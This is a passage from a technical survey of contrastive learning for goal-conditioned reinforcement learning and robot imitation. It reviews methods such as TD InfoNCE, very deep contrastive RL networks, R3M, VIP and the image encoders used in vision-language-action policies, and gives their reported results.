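The gain in data efficiency was largest in a small grid world with 125 states, where the true visit probabilities are known. With 6,500 recorded steps, TD InfoNCE was as accurate as the whole-trajectory version with 10 million, about 1,500 times as many. It needed 130 times less data than C-learning and almost 20 times less than the *successor representation*, an older TD method that stores the visit probabilities in a table. Unlike the whole-trajectory version, TD InfoNCE also joined pieces of trajectories into routes that no recording contained and found a short path when 95% of the recordings took a long one.

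On the harder simulated robot tasks, TD InfoNCE's median success rate was twice that of the strongest baseline, QRL, which learns distances between states and assumes that actions have predictable results. Corrupting 10% of observations sharply reduced QRL's success rate but not TD InfoNCE's. Picking up and sliding objects remained difficult when the observations were images, although no other method made any progress on these tasks.

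The next table covers *offline* learning, where the agent can't collect its own data. It gives success rates for a four-legged robot in mazes of three sizes, with two datasets per size. Cloning here means imitating the recorded actions that led to the goal, and IQL is a TD method that learns from rewards.

| Maze and data | Cloning | IQL | Contrastive RL | QRL | TD InfoNCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
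| small | 65.4% | 87.5% | 79.8% | 76.8% | 84.9% |
| small, diverse | 60.9% | 62.2% | 77.6% | 80.1% | 91.7% |
| medium, play | 58.1% | 71.2% | 72.6% | 76.5% | 86.8% |
| medium, diverse | 67.3% | 70.0% | 71.5% | 73.4% | 82.0% |
| large, play | 32.4% | 39.6% | 48.6% | 52.9% | 47.0% |
| large, diverse | 36.9% | 47.5% | 54.1% | 51.5% | 55.6% |

TD InfoNCE beats contrastive RL by 5 to 14 points in the small and medium mazes but not clearly in the large ones. Joining trajectories should matter most over long distances, so the gain may come more from better estimates than from finding new routes. TD InfoNCE is also more complicated and has more settings to tune.

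### A thousand layers

Networks in reinforcement learning usually have two to five layers. Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, trained contrastive RL with up to 1,024. They used InfoNCE with the score

f(s, a, g) = −‖φ(s, a) − ψ(g)‖

so that reachable goals lie close by. (The paper's formula lacks the minus sign, and without it the loss would push positives apart.) Shortcut connections, layer normalisation and a smooth activation function kept the deep networks trainable. The table shows how many of 1,000 steps the agent spent near its goal:

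| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm, easy pushing | 308 | 762 | 2.5× |
| Four-legged robot, hardest maze | 215 | 387 | 1.8× |
| Four-legged robot, big maze | 61 | 441 | 7.3× |
| Humanoid, open ground | 12.6 | 649 | 52× |
| Humanoid, U-shaped maze | 3.2 | 159 | 50× |
| Humanoid, big maze | 0.06 | 59 | 1,051× |

Wang and colleagues report gains of 2 to 50 times. The largest ratio means little because the shallow agent almost never reached the goal.

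Performance often jumped at a critical depth, which was 8 layers for the four-legged robot in the big maze and 64 for the humanoid in the U-shaped maze. With 4 layers, the humanoid fell or threw itself towards the goal, and with 16 it walked upright. At 256 layers it learned to vault over the maze wall. Results in that maze kept improving until the critic had 1,024 layers. The actor had only 512 because its loss exploded at 1,024. Training took 134 hours, compared with about 3 hours for 4 layers.

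The deep agents did best on all but two of the ten tasks. In those two, both humanoid mazes, SAC learned faster at first but the deep agents eventually caught up. SAC and hindsight relabelling gained nothing from more than four layers. Adding layers also helped more than widening them, since 8 narrow layers outperformed 4 layers with eight times as many units each. Larger batches, which supply more negatives, made little difference to the 4-layer humanoid agent but helped more as the network got deeper.

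Part of the benefit of depth comes from better data. In one experiment, a deep and a shallow network learned from the same data, which a third network collected. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the collector was deep, but both did badly when the collector was shallow. This may be why the benefit did not carry over to offline learning, where going from 4 to 64 layers drastically lowered performance in two of three environments.

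Deeper networks also partly overcome the problem of joining trajectories. Wang and colleagues trained agents in a U-shaped maze only on starts and goals at most 3 units apart, then tested them on goals up to 6 units away. The 4-layer agent reached only the nearest test goal, while the 64-layer agent sometimes reached the farthest. The recorded trajectories contained no positive pairs for such distant goals, so the deeper critic must have generalised from shorter routes.

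### Longer actions, directions and rare goals

Several methods from 2026 extend or adapt contrastive RL. *Three Steps at a Time* (Korniak, Dybek and colleagues, 2026) uses a critic that scores a sequence of actions, usually three, and a policy that outputs such a sequence. It does this because a single action is a poor predictor of where the agent will end up, especially in noisy data. On 11 tasks where the agent collected its own data, the success rate rose by 93% on average. On 18 offline manipulation datasets it rose by 32%, with most of the gain on noisy data. In noisy puzzle tasks it rose from 9% to 34%, but a goal-conditioned version of IQL reaches 40%.

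Korniak and colleagues tested whether action sequences improve the critic itself by measuring how often it picked the true future state out of a batch. A critic that saw one action was about 4.5 percentage points more accurate than one that saw only the state, and a critic that saw 30 actions was about 9.5 points more accurate. But a policy trained with the 30-action critic almost never succeeded, while one trained with a five-action critic succeeded 72% of the time. When the researchers transferred the 30-action critic's values to a five-action critic, a policy trained on that critic succeeded about 50% of the time. The 30-action critic had therefore learned something useful, and the harder part was evidently choosing 30 good actions at once.

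Contrastive learning on actions and goals can also be used to learn a representation instead of a value function. *Exploiting Local Dynamics Regularity for Reusable Skills in Offline Hierarchical RL* (Daval, Peri and colleagues, 2026) uses a state and a nearby goal as the context and the action sequence between them as the positive. Situations that call for the same movements then get similar representations, wherever they occur in a maze. Adding this loss to HIQL, a method that plans through intermediate goals, improved its performance on 20 of 22 tasks.

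Swaminathan, Gondha and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, change what the policy receives. The usual policy gets the goal's raw coordinates, which may point straight through a wall. Theirs gets the direction and distance from ψ(current position) to ψ(goal), in the space where the critic has already learned which places are close in travel time. During training the agent also heads for intermediate waypoints, which it picks from states it has visited. The table gives success rates for six of the nine tasks, averaged over five runs:

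| Task | Contrastive RL | Direction and waypoints | Direction only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm, easy pushing | 4.4% | 55.4% | 74.2% |
| Arm, hard pushing | 28.8% | 47.7% | 69.0% |
| Four-legged robot, big maze | 18.3% | 29.9% | 28.4% |
| Humanoid, U-shaped maze | 0.0% | 8.4% | 0.0% |
| Four-legged robot, moving an obstacle | 45.6% | 42.7% | 19.5% |
| Four-legged robot, moving a ball | 22.6% | 12.9% | 21.4% |

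The full method beat contrastive RL on seven of the nine tasks. Most of the gain comes from the direction, while the waypoints help where the agent rarely reaches the goal early in training. The larger input adds parameters, but a standard policy of the same size reached only 4.7% on easy pushing. Reversing the direction in a test maze cut success from 45.8% to 0.2%, which shows that the policy follows it.

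Goals that the agent seldom visits pose another problem, because the critic sees few positives for them. *ViSA* (visited-state augmentation) adds states from late in the same run. Nakamura, Yamanokuchi and colleagues (2026), in *ViSA*, do not simply treat such a state x′ as another positive. They use the identity

I((s, a); x) = I((s, a); (x, x′)) − I((s, a); x′ | x)

where x is the ordinary positive. The left side is what contrastive RL already tries to maximise, so the goal of training stays the same, but estimating the right side makes the encoders learn from the late states too. The second term is essential. Without it, the agent did worse than ordinary contrastive RL at turning a valve at constant speed. Raising γ to get more distant positives did not help either.

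In six simulated tasks, ViSA generally matched or beat earlier versions of contrastive RL, with the clearest gains on the harder variants. Nakamura and colleagues also trained a real three-fingered robot hand to turn a valve to a given angle, starting from a policy learned in simulation. The hand succeeded about 60% of the time, roughly 1.5 times as often as with ordinary contrastive RL. The simulated results come from only three runs per method, and the rule for picking late states needs manual tuning for each task.

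## Contrastive features for imitation and robot learning

An agent can use contrastive features to learn from a demonstration in two ways. If the demonstrator's actions were recorded, the agent can learn to copy them (*behavioural cloning*), with the representation of each camera image as the policy's input. If there is only a video, the agent can learn by trial and error, with a reward that increases as its own camera images get closer to those in the video in representation space. Cloning requires a representation that keeps whatever determines the next action, while the reward requires distances that shrink as the task progresses.

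### Two cameras and one cup

Distances between raw pixels would make a poor reward, because a person pouring a drink looks nothing like a robot arm doing the same. Sermanet, Lynch and colleagues (2017), in *Time-Contrastive Networks*, trained an encoder to ignore such differences. Two smartphones film the same scene from different angles. The context c is a frame from one camera, the positive x is the frame that the other camera took at the same moment, and the negative x⁻ is a frame from slightly earlier or later in the same recording. Training pushes the encoder f towards

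‖f(c) − f(x)‖² + 0.2 < ‖f(c) − f(x⁻)‖²

This is a *triplet loss*, which handles one negative at a time. Losses that compare several negatives at once gave similar results.

The positive shows the scene from another angle, so details of the viewpoint don't help to identify the positive. The room and the cup don't help either, because the negative shows them too. The useful cues are those that change from one moment to the next, such as the tilt of the bottle or the level of the liquid.

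The encoder started from a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs and had an output of only 32 numbers. After training on 11 minutes of pouring, Sermanet and colleagues tested whether it could find the corresponding moment in a different video. They also tested whether the nearest frame agreed on details such as whether the liquid was flowing:

| Encoder | Alignment error | Error on details |
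|---|---|---|
| random choice | 28.1% | 54.2% |
| ImageNet features | 29.8% | 51.9% |
| one camera | 25.8% | 24.3% |
| two cameras | 18.8% | 21.4% |

The one-camera version takes its positives from within 0.2 seconds of the context and its negatives from further away.

For the reward, let v_t be the representation of the demonstration at step t and w_t that of the robot's camera image:

R = −α‖w_t − v_t‖² − β√(ε + ‖w_t − v_t‖²)

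where α, β and ε are constants. The first term dominates when the robot is far from the demonstration, and the second keeps the reward sensitive to small errors when it is close.

A real robot arm learned to pour beads from a single video of a person pouring liquid, after 10 rounds of 10 attempts, using a reward based on the multi-camera encoder's features. It failed when the reward used the one-camera encoder or ImageNet features instead. The multi-camera encoder was trained on about an hour of video, a third of which showed robot arms handling cups. Sermanet and colleagues found these clips important for matching the robot's movements to a person's. They trained a separate encoder for each task. The reward compares frames at the same time step, so the robot has to keep pace with the demonstrator.

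### Learning Atari games from YouTube

Most internet videos are each shot with a single camera, and no two show exactly the same events. *Playing hard exploration games by watching YouTube* (Aytar, Pfaff and colleagues, 2018) used recordings of Atari games that differed in colour, resolution, cropping, and the players' routes and speed.

They trained the encoder on two classification tasks. In the first, a network receives two frames from one video and classifies the gap between them as 0, 1, 2, 3–4, 5–20 or 21–200 frames. The second task is the same but pairs a frame with a snippet of sound, since games often play a sound when something important happens, such as the player picking up a key. With only the classes "same moment" and "far apart", the second task would amount to telling real pairs from decoys.

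To check the result, they took a frame from one video, found its nearest neighbour in a second video, and then found that neighbour's nearest neighbour in the first. The search returned to within one frame of the start in 44.2% of cases, compared with 32.2% for the one-camera version of Time-Contrastive Networks and 30.5% for raw pixels.

The reward comes from another video, in which every 16th frame is a checkpoint. The agent earns 0.5 points when the cosine similarity between the centred representations of its own screen and the checkpoint exceeds 0.5. It has to collect the checkpoints roughly in order, with no time limit for each one. The next table gives the average scores of the best policies over 200 games. DQfD is an earlier agent that learned from demonstrations with recorded actions and rewards.

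| Game | DQfD | Average human | Video reward only | Video and game reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 4,660 | 4,743 | 37,233 | 58,175 |
| Pitfall! | 57 | 6,464 | 54,912 | 76,813 |
| Private Eye | 42,457 | 69,571 | 98,213 | 98,763 |

Without the video, the same learning algorithm never scored in the first two games, where the first points come only after a long sequence of correct moves. The agent also needed the learned representation. With checkpoints in pixel space instead, it reached about 17,000 points in Private Eye and made no progress in the other games.

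Aytar and colleagues also used the frozen encoder as the input to the policy in Montezuma's Revenge. The agent did slightly worse than one that learned its own visual features, but far better than earlier agents.

### R3M: features from human video

Robot demonstrations are hard to collect, while videos of people using their hands are plentiful. In *R3M*, Nair, Rajeswaran and colleagues (2022) trained an encoder on such videos, froze it, and then trained a small policy network on its outputs using a few robot demonstrations. The videos came from Ego4D, which has more than 3,500 hours of video that people filmed with head-mounted cameras, with short descriptions of what they were doing.

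The first part of the loss takes three frames from one clip, in the order i, j, k, and one frame from another clip, with representation z′:

−ln [exp(S(zᵢ, zⱼ)) / (exp(S(zᵢ, zⱼ)) + exp(S(zᵢ, z_k)) + exp(S(zᵢ, z′)))]

The score S is the negative distance between two representations. The first part of the loss is InfoNCE with three candidates, where the correct one is the frame nearest in time. The second part is also contrastive and uses a small network to score how well the change from the first frame to a later one fits a description such as "putting the apple on the plate". This score should rise as the clip goes on and be higher for the clip's own description than for a mismatched one. The third part penalises large values to keep most entries of the representation near zero.

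Nair and colleagues tested the encoder on 12 simulated tasks, including opening a microwave and turning a pen with a robot hand. Each policy learned from between 5 and 25 demonstrations, or between 25 and 100 for the robot hand. The average success rate was 62.4%, more than 10 points above CLIP and MoCo and more than 20 above a network trained from scratch. It fell to 53.2% without the language loss, but only to 59.4% without the penalty and 60.4% without random crops.

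R3M's training videos explain only part of its lead over MoCo. In the simulated kitchen, MoCo succeeded about 34% of the time when trained on ImageNet and 42% when trained on the same Ego4D frames as R3M. R3M succeeded 53% of the time, so the choice of loss mattered at least as much as the data.

With 20 demonstrations per task, a real robot in a student's flat averaged 56% success over five household tasks using R3M features and 24% using CLIP features. The two were close for shutting a drawer (80% and 70%), but the robot folded a towel (40%) and put lettuce in a pan (60%) only with R3M. Each task's rate comes from ten attempts.

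### VIP: learning how far away the goal is

Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training*, used the same videos and network as R3M but wanted a reward as well as features. Their method, *VIP*, treats the last frame of a clip as a goal g and learns a goal-reaching value function. The videos contain no actions, but the loss doesn't need them. Let D(o) = ‖φ(o) − φ(g)‖ be the distance from frame o to the goal. Then the loss is

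(1 − γ) E[D(o₁)] + ln E[exp(1 + γD(o′) − D(o))]

where o₁ is the first frame of the clip, o and o′ are successive frames before the goal, and γ is the discount. (The final formula in the paper has the signs of the two distances in the exponent reversed from its own derivation. With those signs, a constant encoder would be optimal.)

The first term pulls the start of the clip towards the goal. The second discourages D(o) from falling below 1 + γD(o′), so each frame has to be about one step further from the goal than the next. If D(o) equals 1 + γD(o′) throughout the clip and the goal is T steps from the start, the second term is zero and the loss is 1 − γᵀ, whereas an encoder that maps every frame to the same point has a loss of 1.

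In R3M's loss, the closer frame is the positive and more distant frames are negatives. VIP's loss can be rearranged to resemble InfoNCE, but with the roles reversed, so the distant first frame is the positive and the frames in between act as negatives. Those frames move away from the goal only because their distance from it in the embedding has to reflect the number of steps remaining. Ma and colleagues call this *implicit time contrast*.

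For a new task, the user provides a picture of the finished result, and the reward at each step is D(o) − D(o′), the progress towards that picture. In a simulated kitchen with 12 tasks, a planner tried random action sequences and chose among them by this reward. It succeeded about 30% of the time, and about 44% when it could try more sequences. With other encoders, trying more sequences often made the results worse, because the planner found actions that increased the reward without advancing the task.

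VIP's reward can also improve cloning, by giving more weight to the demonstrated actions that made the most progress. Ma and colleagues compared weighted and ordinary cloning on a real robot, with about 20 demonstrations per task and ten attempts per figure:

| Task | VIP, weighted | VIP, ordinary | R3M, weighted | R3M, ordinary | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close a drawer | 100% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 30% |
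| Push a bottle | 90% | 50% | 70% | 50% | 40% |
| Place a melon | 60% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Fold a towel | 90% | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

VIP's advantage comes largely from the reward it provides. When the features were used only for behavior cloning, VIP did moderately well, and R3M was no better overall than a network trained from scratch. R3M did better in its own paper's tests, which also used 20 demonstrations and included folding a towel. Because the attempts were so few and the set-ups differed, neither result establishes how much R3M helps on real robots.

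### Augmentation explains much of the gain

Ma and colleagues also trained VIP on only the 20 robot demonstrations, and it failed on every task. In *An Empirical Investigation of Representation Learning for Imitation*, Chen, Toyer and colleagues (2022) systematically examined whether a contrastive loss helps at all without a large outside dataset. They chose ten tasks from three sets: control of simulated bodies, video games with randomly generated levels, and simple two-dimensional puzzles about moving objects.

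The study compared five losses. The two contrastive ones were SimCLR and a simple version of CPC that predicts the next frame. The other three involved reconstructing the image with a variational autoencoder (VAE), predicting the next frame from the current one and the action, and predicting the action from two successive frames. Each loss either trained the encoder before cloning or served as an auxiliary loss during cloning. The training images came mostly from the demonstrations themselves. The baseline was cloning with randomly altered images and no extra loss.

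These are some of the average scores when the loss came first. Each set of tasks has its own scale.

| Task | SimCLR | CPC | VAE | Cloning, augmented | Cloning, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run (cheetah) | 687 | 661 | 458 | 690 | 617 |
| Reach a target | 907 | 893 | 880 | 874 | 452 |
| Spin an object | 726 | 723 | 751 | 730 | 940 |
| Fruitbot, new levels | 13.4 | 14.7 | 13.2 | 13.7 | 2.2 |
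| Miner, new levels | 2.6 | 3.1 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| Match regions | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Move to a region | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.81 |

Almost all the improvement over plain cloning comes from augmentation. None of the losses was consistently better than the augmented baseline, and the significance tests did not correct for the large number of comparisons. Augmentation can also do harm. In the spinning task, the right action depends on the finger's angle, so rotating the image changes which action is right.

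As auxiliary losses, the same methods brought small gains on most of the control tasks but often lowered performance on the games. CPC reduced performance almost to zero on two of the puzzles, including matching regions, where the score fell from 0.43 to 0.01. Chen and colleagues also tried *generative adversarial imitation learning*, which trains the policy to produce behaviour that a classifier cannot distinguish from the demonstrator's. Here too, pretraining the encoder made little difference.

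This is strong evidence that a contrastive loss adds little when it is applied only to the policy's own training data. It doesn't contradict R3M, whose encoder was pretrained on thousands of hours of other video.

### No encoder wins everywhere

With outside data, the best encoder depends on the task. Majumdar, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Where are we in the search for an Artificial Visual Cortex*, tested frozen encoders on 17 tasks from seven benchmarks. MVP is a masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in hidden parts of images. The last column shows a network that started from random weights and learned only from the task. All figures are success rates or normalised scores in per cent:

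| Benchmark | CLIP | R3M | VIP | MVP | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot hand | 47.3 | 73.3 | 54.0 | 53.3 | 44.0 |
| Arm on a tabletop | 75.5 | 96.0 | 90.1 | 87.5 | 49.9 |
| DeepMind Control | 55.5 | 81.1 | 72.5 | 69.2 | 43.5 |
| Three-fingered hand | 62.0 | 69.2 | 66.7 | 74.1 | 56.1 |
| Find a named object | 56.6 | 22.7 | 26.4 | 55.0 | 28.5 |
| Find the place in a picture | 52.2 | 30.6 | 48.8 | 68.1 | 62.5 |
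| Drive up and pick up an object | 49.8 | 33.2 | 7.2 | 65.4 | 47.6 |
| Average | 57.0 | 58.0 | 52.3 | 67.5 | 47.4 |

R3M did best on three of the four benchmarks that don't involve navigation and worst at finding objects and places, where it did worse than even training from scratch. CLIP did best at finding an object by name, which fits its training on captions. The table can't show which loss is best, because the encoders also differ in size, architecture and training data.

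Majumdar and colleagues then trained their own masked autoencoder on more than 4,000 hours of video and ImageNet. It beat the best of these encoders by 1.2 points on average, but not on every benchmark. After they adapted it to each domain, it matched or beat the best earlier results on all seven.

*On the Utility of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Policy Learning* (2026) points out that common simulated benchmarks mostly test coarse movements. Of the 50 tasks in Meta-World, a popular benchmark, only two involve inserting one object into another, and both leave plenty of room for error. An encoder that does well on Meta-World may still miss details as small as the narrow gap between two books.

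### Why control needs different features

Chen and colleagues suggest that actions depend on finer details than image classes do. Images of a plane and a deer differ in background, colour and texture, whereas in a navigation task, turning by a few degrees can change the correct action from "left" to "right" while the image looks almost the same. A contrastive loss does not push the encoder to represent the small detail if a larger one already identifies the positive.

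In the game CoinRun, the background shifts as the player moves. An encoder trained on it with SimCLR responded mostly to the background, although obstacles and coins matter more to the player. In the spinning task, the background hardly changes, and the same loss made the encoder respond to the moving object.

In CoinRun, a VAE's representations grouped frames by the demonstrator's expected return better than by action. Chen and colleagues therefore suspect that learned features may suit rewards and values better than policies. VIP's results on the real robot also suggest this, but learned features failed to improve adversarial imitation, which is evidence against the idea because the classifier there acts as a reward.

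Another problem is that frames close in time look alike but can require very different actions, and R3M's loss makes their representations even more alike. For example, a gripper moving down to a block and one lifting it a moment later produce nearly the same image. Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *When Pre-trained Visual Representations Fall Short*, found this overlap in the features of many kinds of frozen encoders. They gave the policy an additional input encoding the number of steps since the start, and tested 14 encoders on ten simulated tasks with 25 demonstrations each. Success at picking objects out of a bin rose by 16.4 points from below 50%.

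R3M and VIP also gained substantially, VIP by about 15% on average, although both had trained on the order of frames. Features can evidently encode which frames are close in time without encoding how much of the task is done. A step counter is only a rough measure of progress, and Tsagkas and colleagues expect it to work poorly in long tasks with several stages.

Policies on frozen features also failed when the lighting or the texture of the table changed. Tsagkas and colleagues replaced the single vector for the whole image with a learned weighted average of patch features, so that the policy could ignore the table. This raised success up to threefold on some tasks in altered scenes, but raised the average in unaltered scenes only from 63.1% to 66.4%. Masked autoencoders gained most, while CLIP gained nothing, plausibly because its training compares whole images with captions.

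Linear probes are one way to find such gaps in advance. *Capturing Visual Environment Structure Correlates with Control Performance* (2026) finds that representations that capture more of the environment's structure tend to perform better at control. This result relies on access to the true state of every object, which a simulator provides.

### Contrastive encoders in vision-language-action policies

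Many current robots use *vision-language-action* (VLA) policies. An image encoder turns camera images into vectors, a language model processes them along with an instruction such as "put the carrot on the plate", and the policy outputs a short series of movements. Most of the network comes from a vision-language model already trained on images and text. Contrastive learning is often used to train the image encoder. OpenVLA, for example, combines features from SigLIP with features from DINOv2, which was trained without captions. *DINO-WAM* (2026) encodes the images with DINOv2 and the instruction with CLIP's text encoder.

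*VLM4VLA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) turned a range of vision-language models into robot policies using the same method, which added less than 1% new parameters. Starting from a trained model consistently beat starting from scratch, but a model's general ability with images and text poorly predicted how well it controlled a robot. The image encoder was the main bottleneck. Fine-tuning it on robot data was essential for good control and mattered more than fine-tuning the language part. Training the encoder on actions beforehand helped even if it then stayed frozen.

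Fine-tuning also gave better results in other experiments. *CamAct* (2026) reports 98.1% success on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, when the whole network is trainable, and 75.6% when the vision-language part is frozen. *Sensorimotor Alignment* (2026) compares how well the features of two versions of one policy match robot trajectories, and reports scores 38% to 49% lower for the version with a frozen image encoder.

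Several studies swapped the encoder and kept the rest of the policy. In *Look Before Acting* (2026), a policy that used SigLIP succeeded 65.5% of the time on four tasks. Adding DINOv3 features raised this to 88% in the best version, while adding SigLIP features instead raised it to 77%. The paper's explanation is that SigLIP learns to match images with text, while DINOv3 represents position and shape more precisely.

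*HyperVLA* (2025) gives average success rates on two groups of simulated tasks:

| Image encoder | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP, frozen | 34% | 1% |
| DINOv2, frozen | 54% | 15% |
| CLIP, fine-tuned | 59% | 27% |

Frozen SigLIP did worst, but the software could not fine-tune it. Fine-tuned CLIP, also a contrastive model, did better than frozen DINOv2. Fine-tuned DINOv2 did best, so neither fine-tuning nor the original training alone explains the differences.

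*Spatially Prompted Visual Trajectory Prediction for Egocentric Manipulation* (2026) used frozen encoders to predict how a hand would move. SigLIP was better than DINOv2 at predicting rotation, though DINOv2 was slightly better at predicting the final position (an average error of 11.5 cm, against 12.0 cm for SigLIP). A policy that has to follow instructions also needs features that connect to words, which may be one reason OpenVLA uses both encoders.

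Researchers are also still developing losses that, like R3M's, link the order of frames to language or actions. DecisionNCE (2024) adapts the contrastive loss to video clips and their instructions. *CLASS* (2025) uses the demonstrated action sequences to supervise contrastive learning, and includes tests with cameras that move during the demonstration. *Frame-Level Temporal Alignment for Human-to-Robot Visual Adaptation* (2026) returns to the problem of matching a person's actions in a video to a robot's, moment by moment, which Time-Contrastive Networks addressed with two smartphones.
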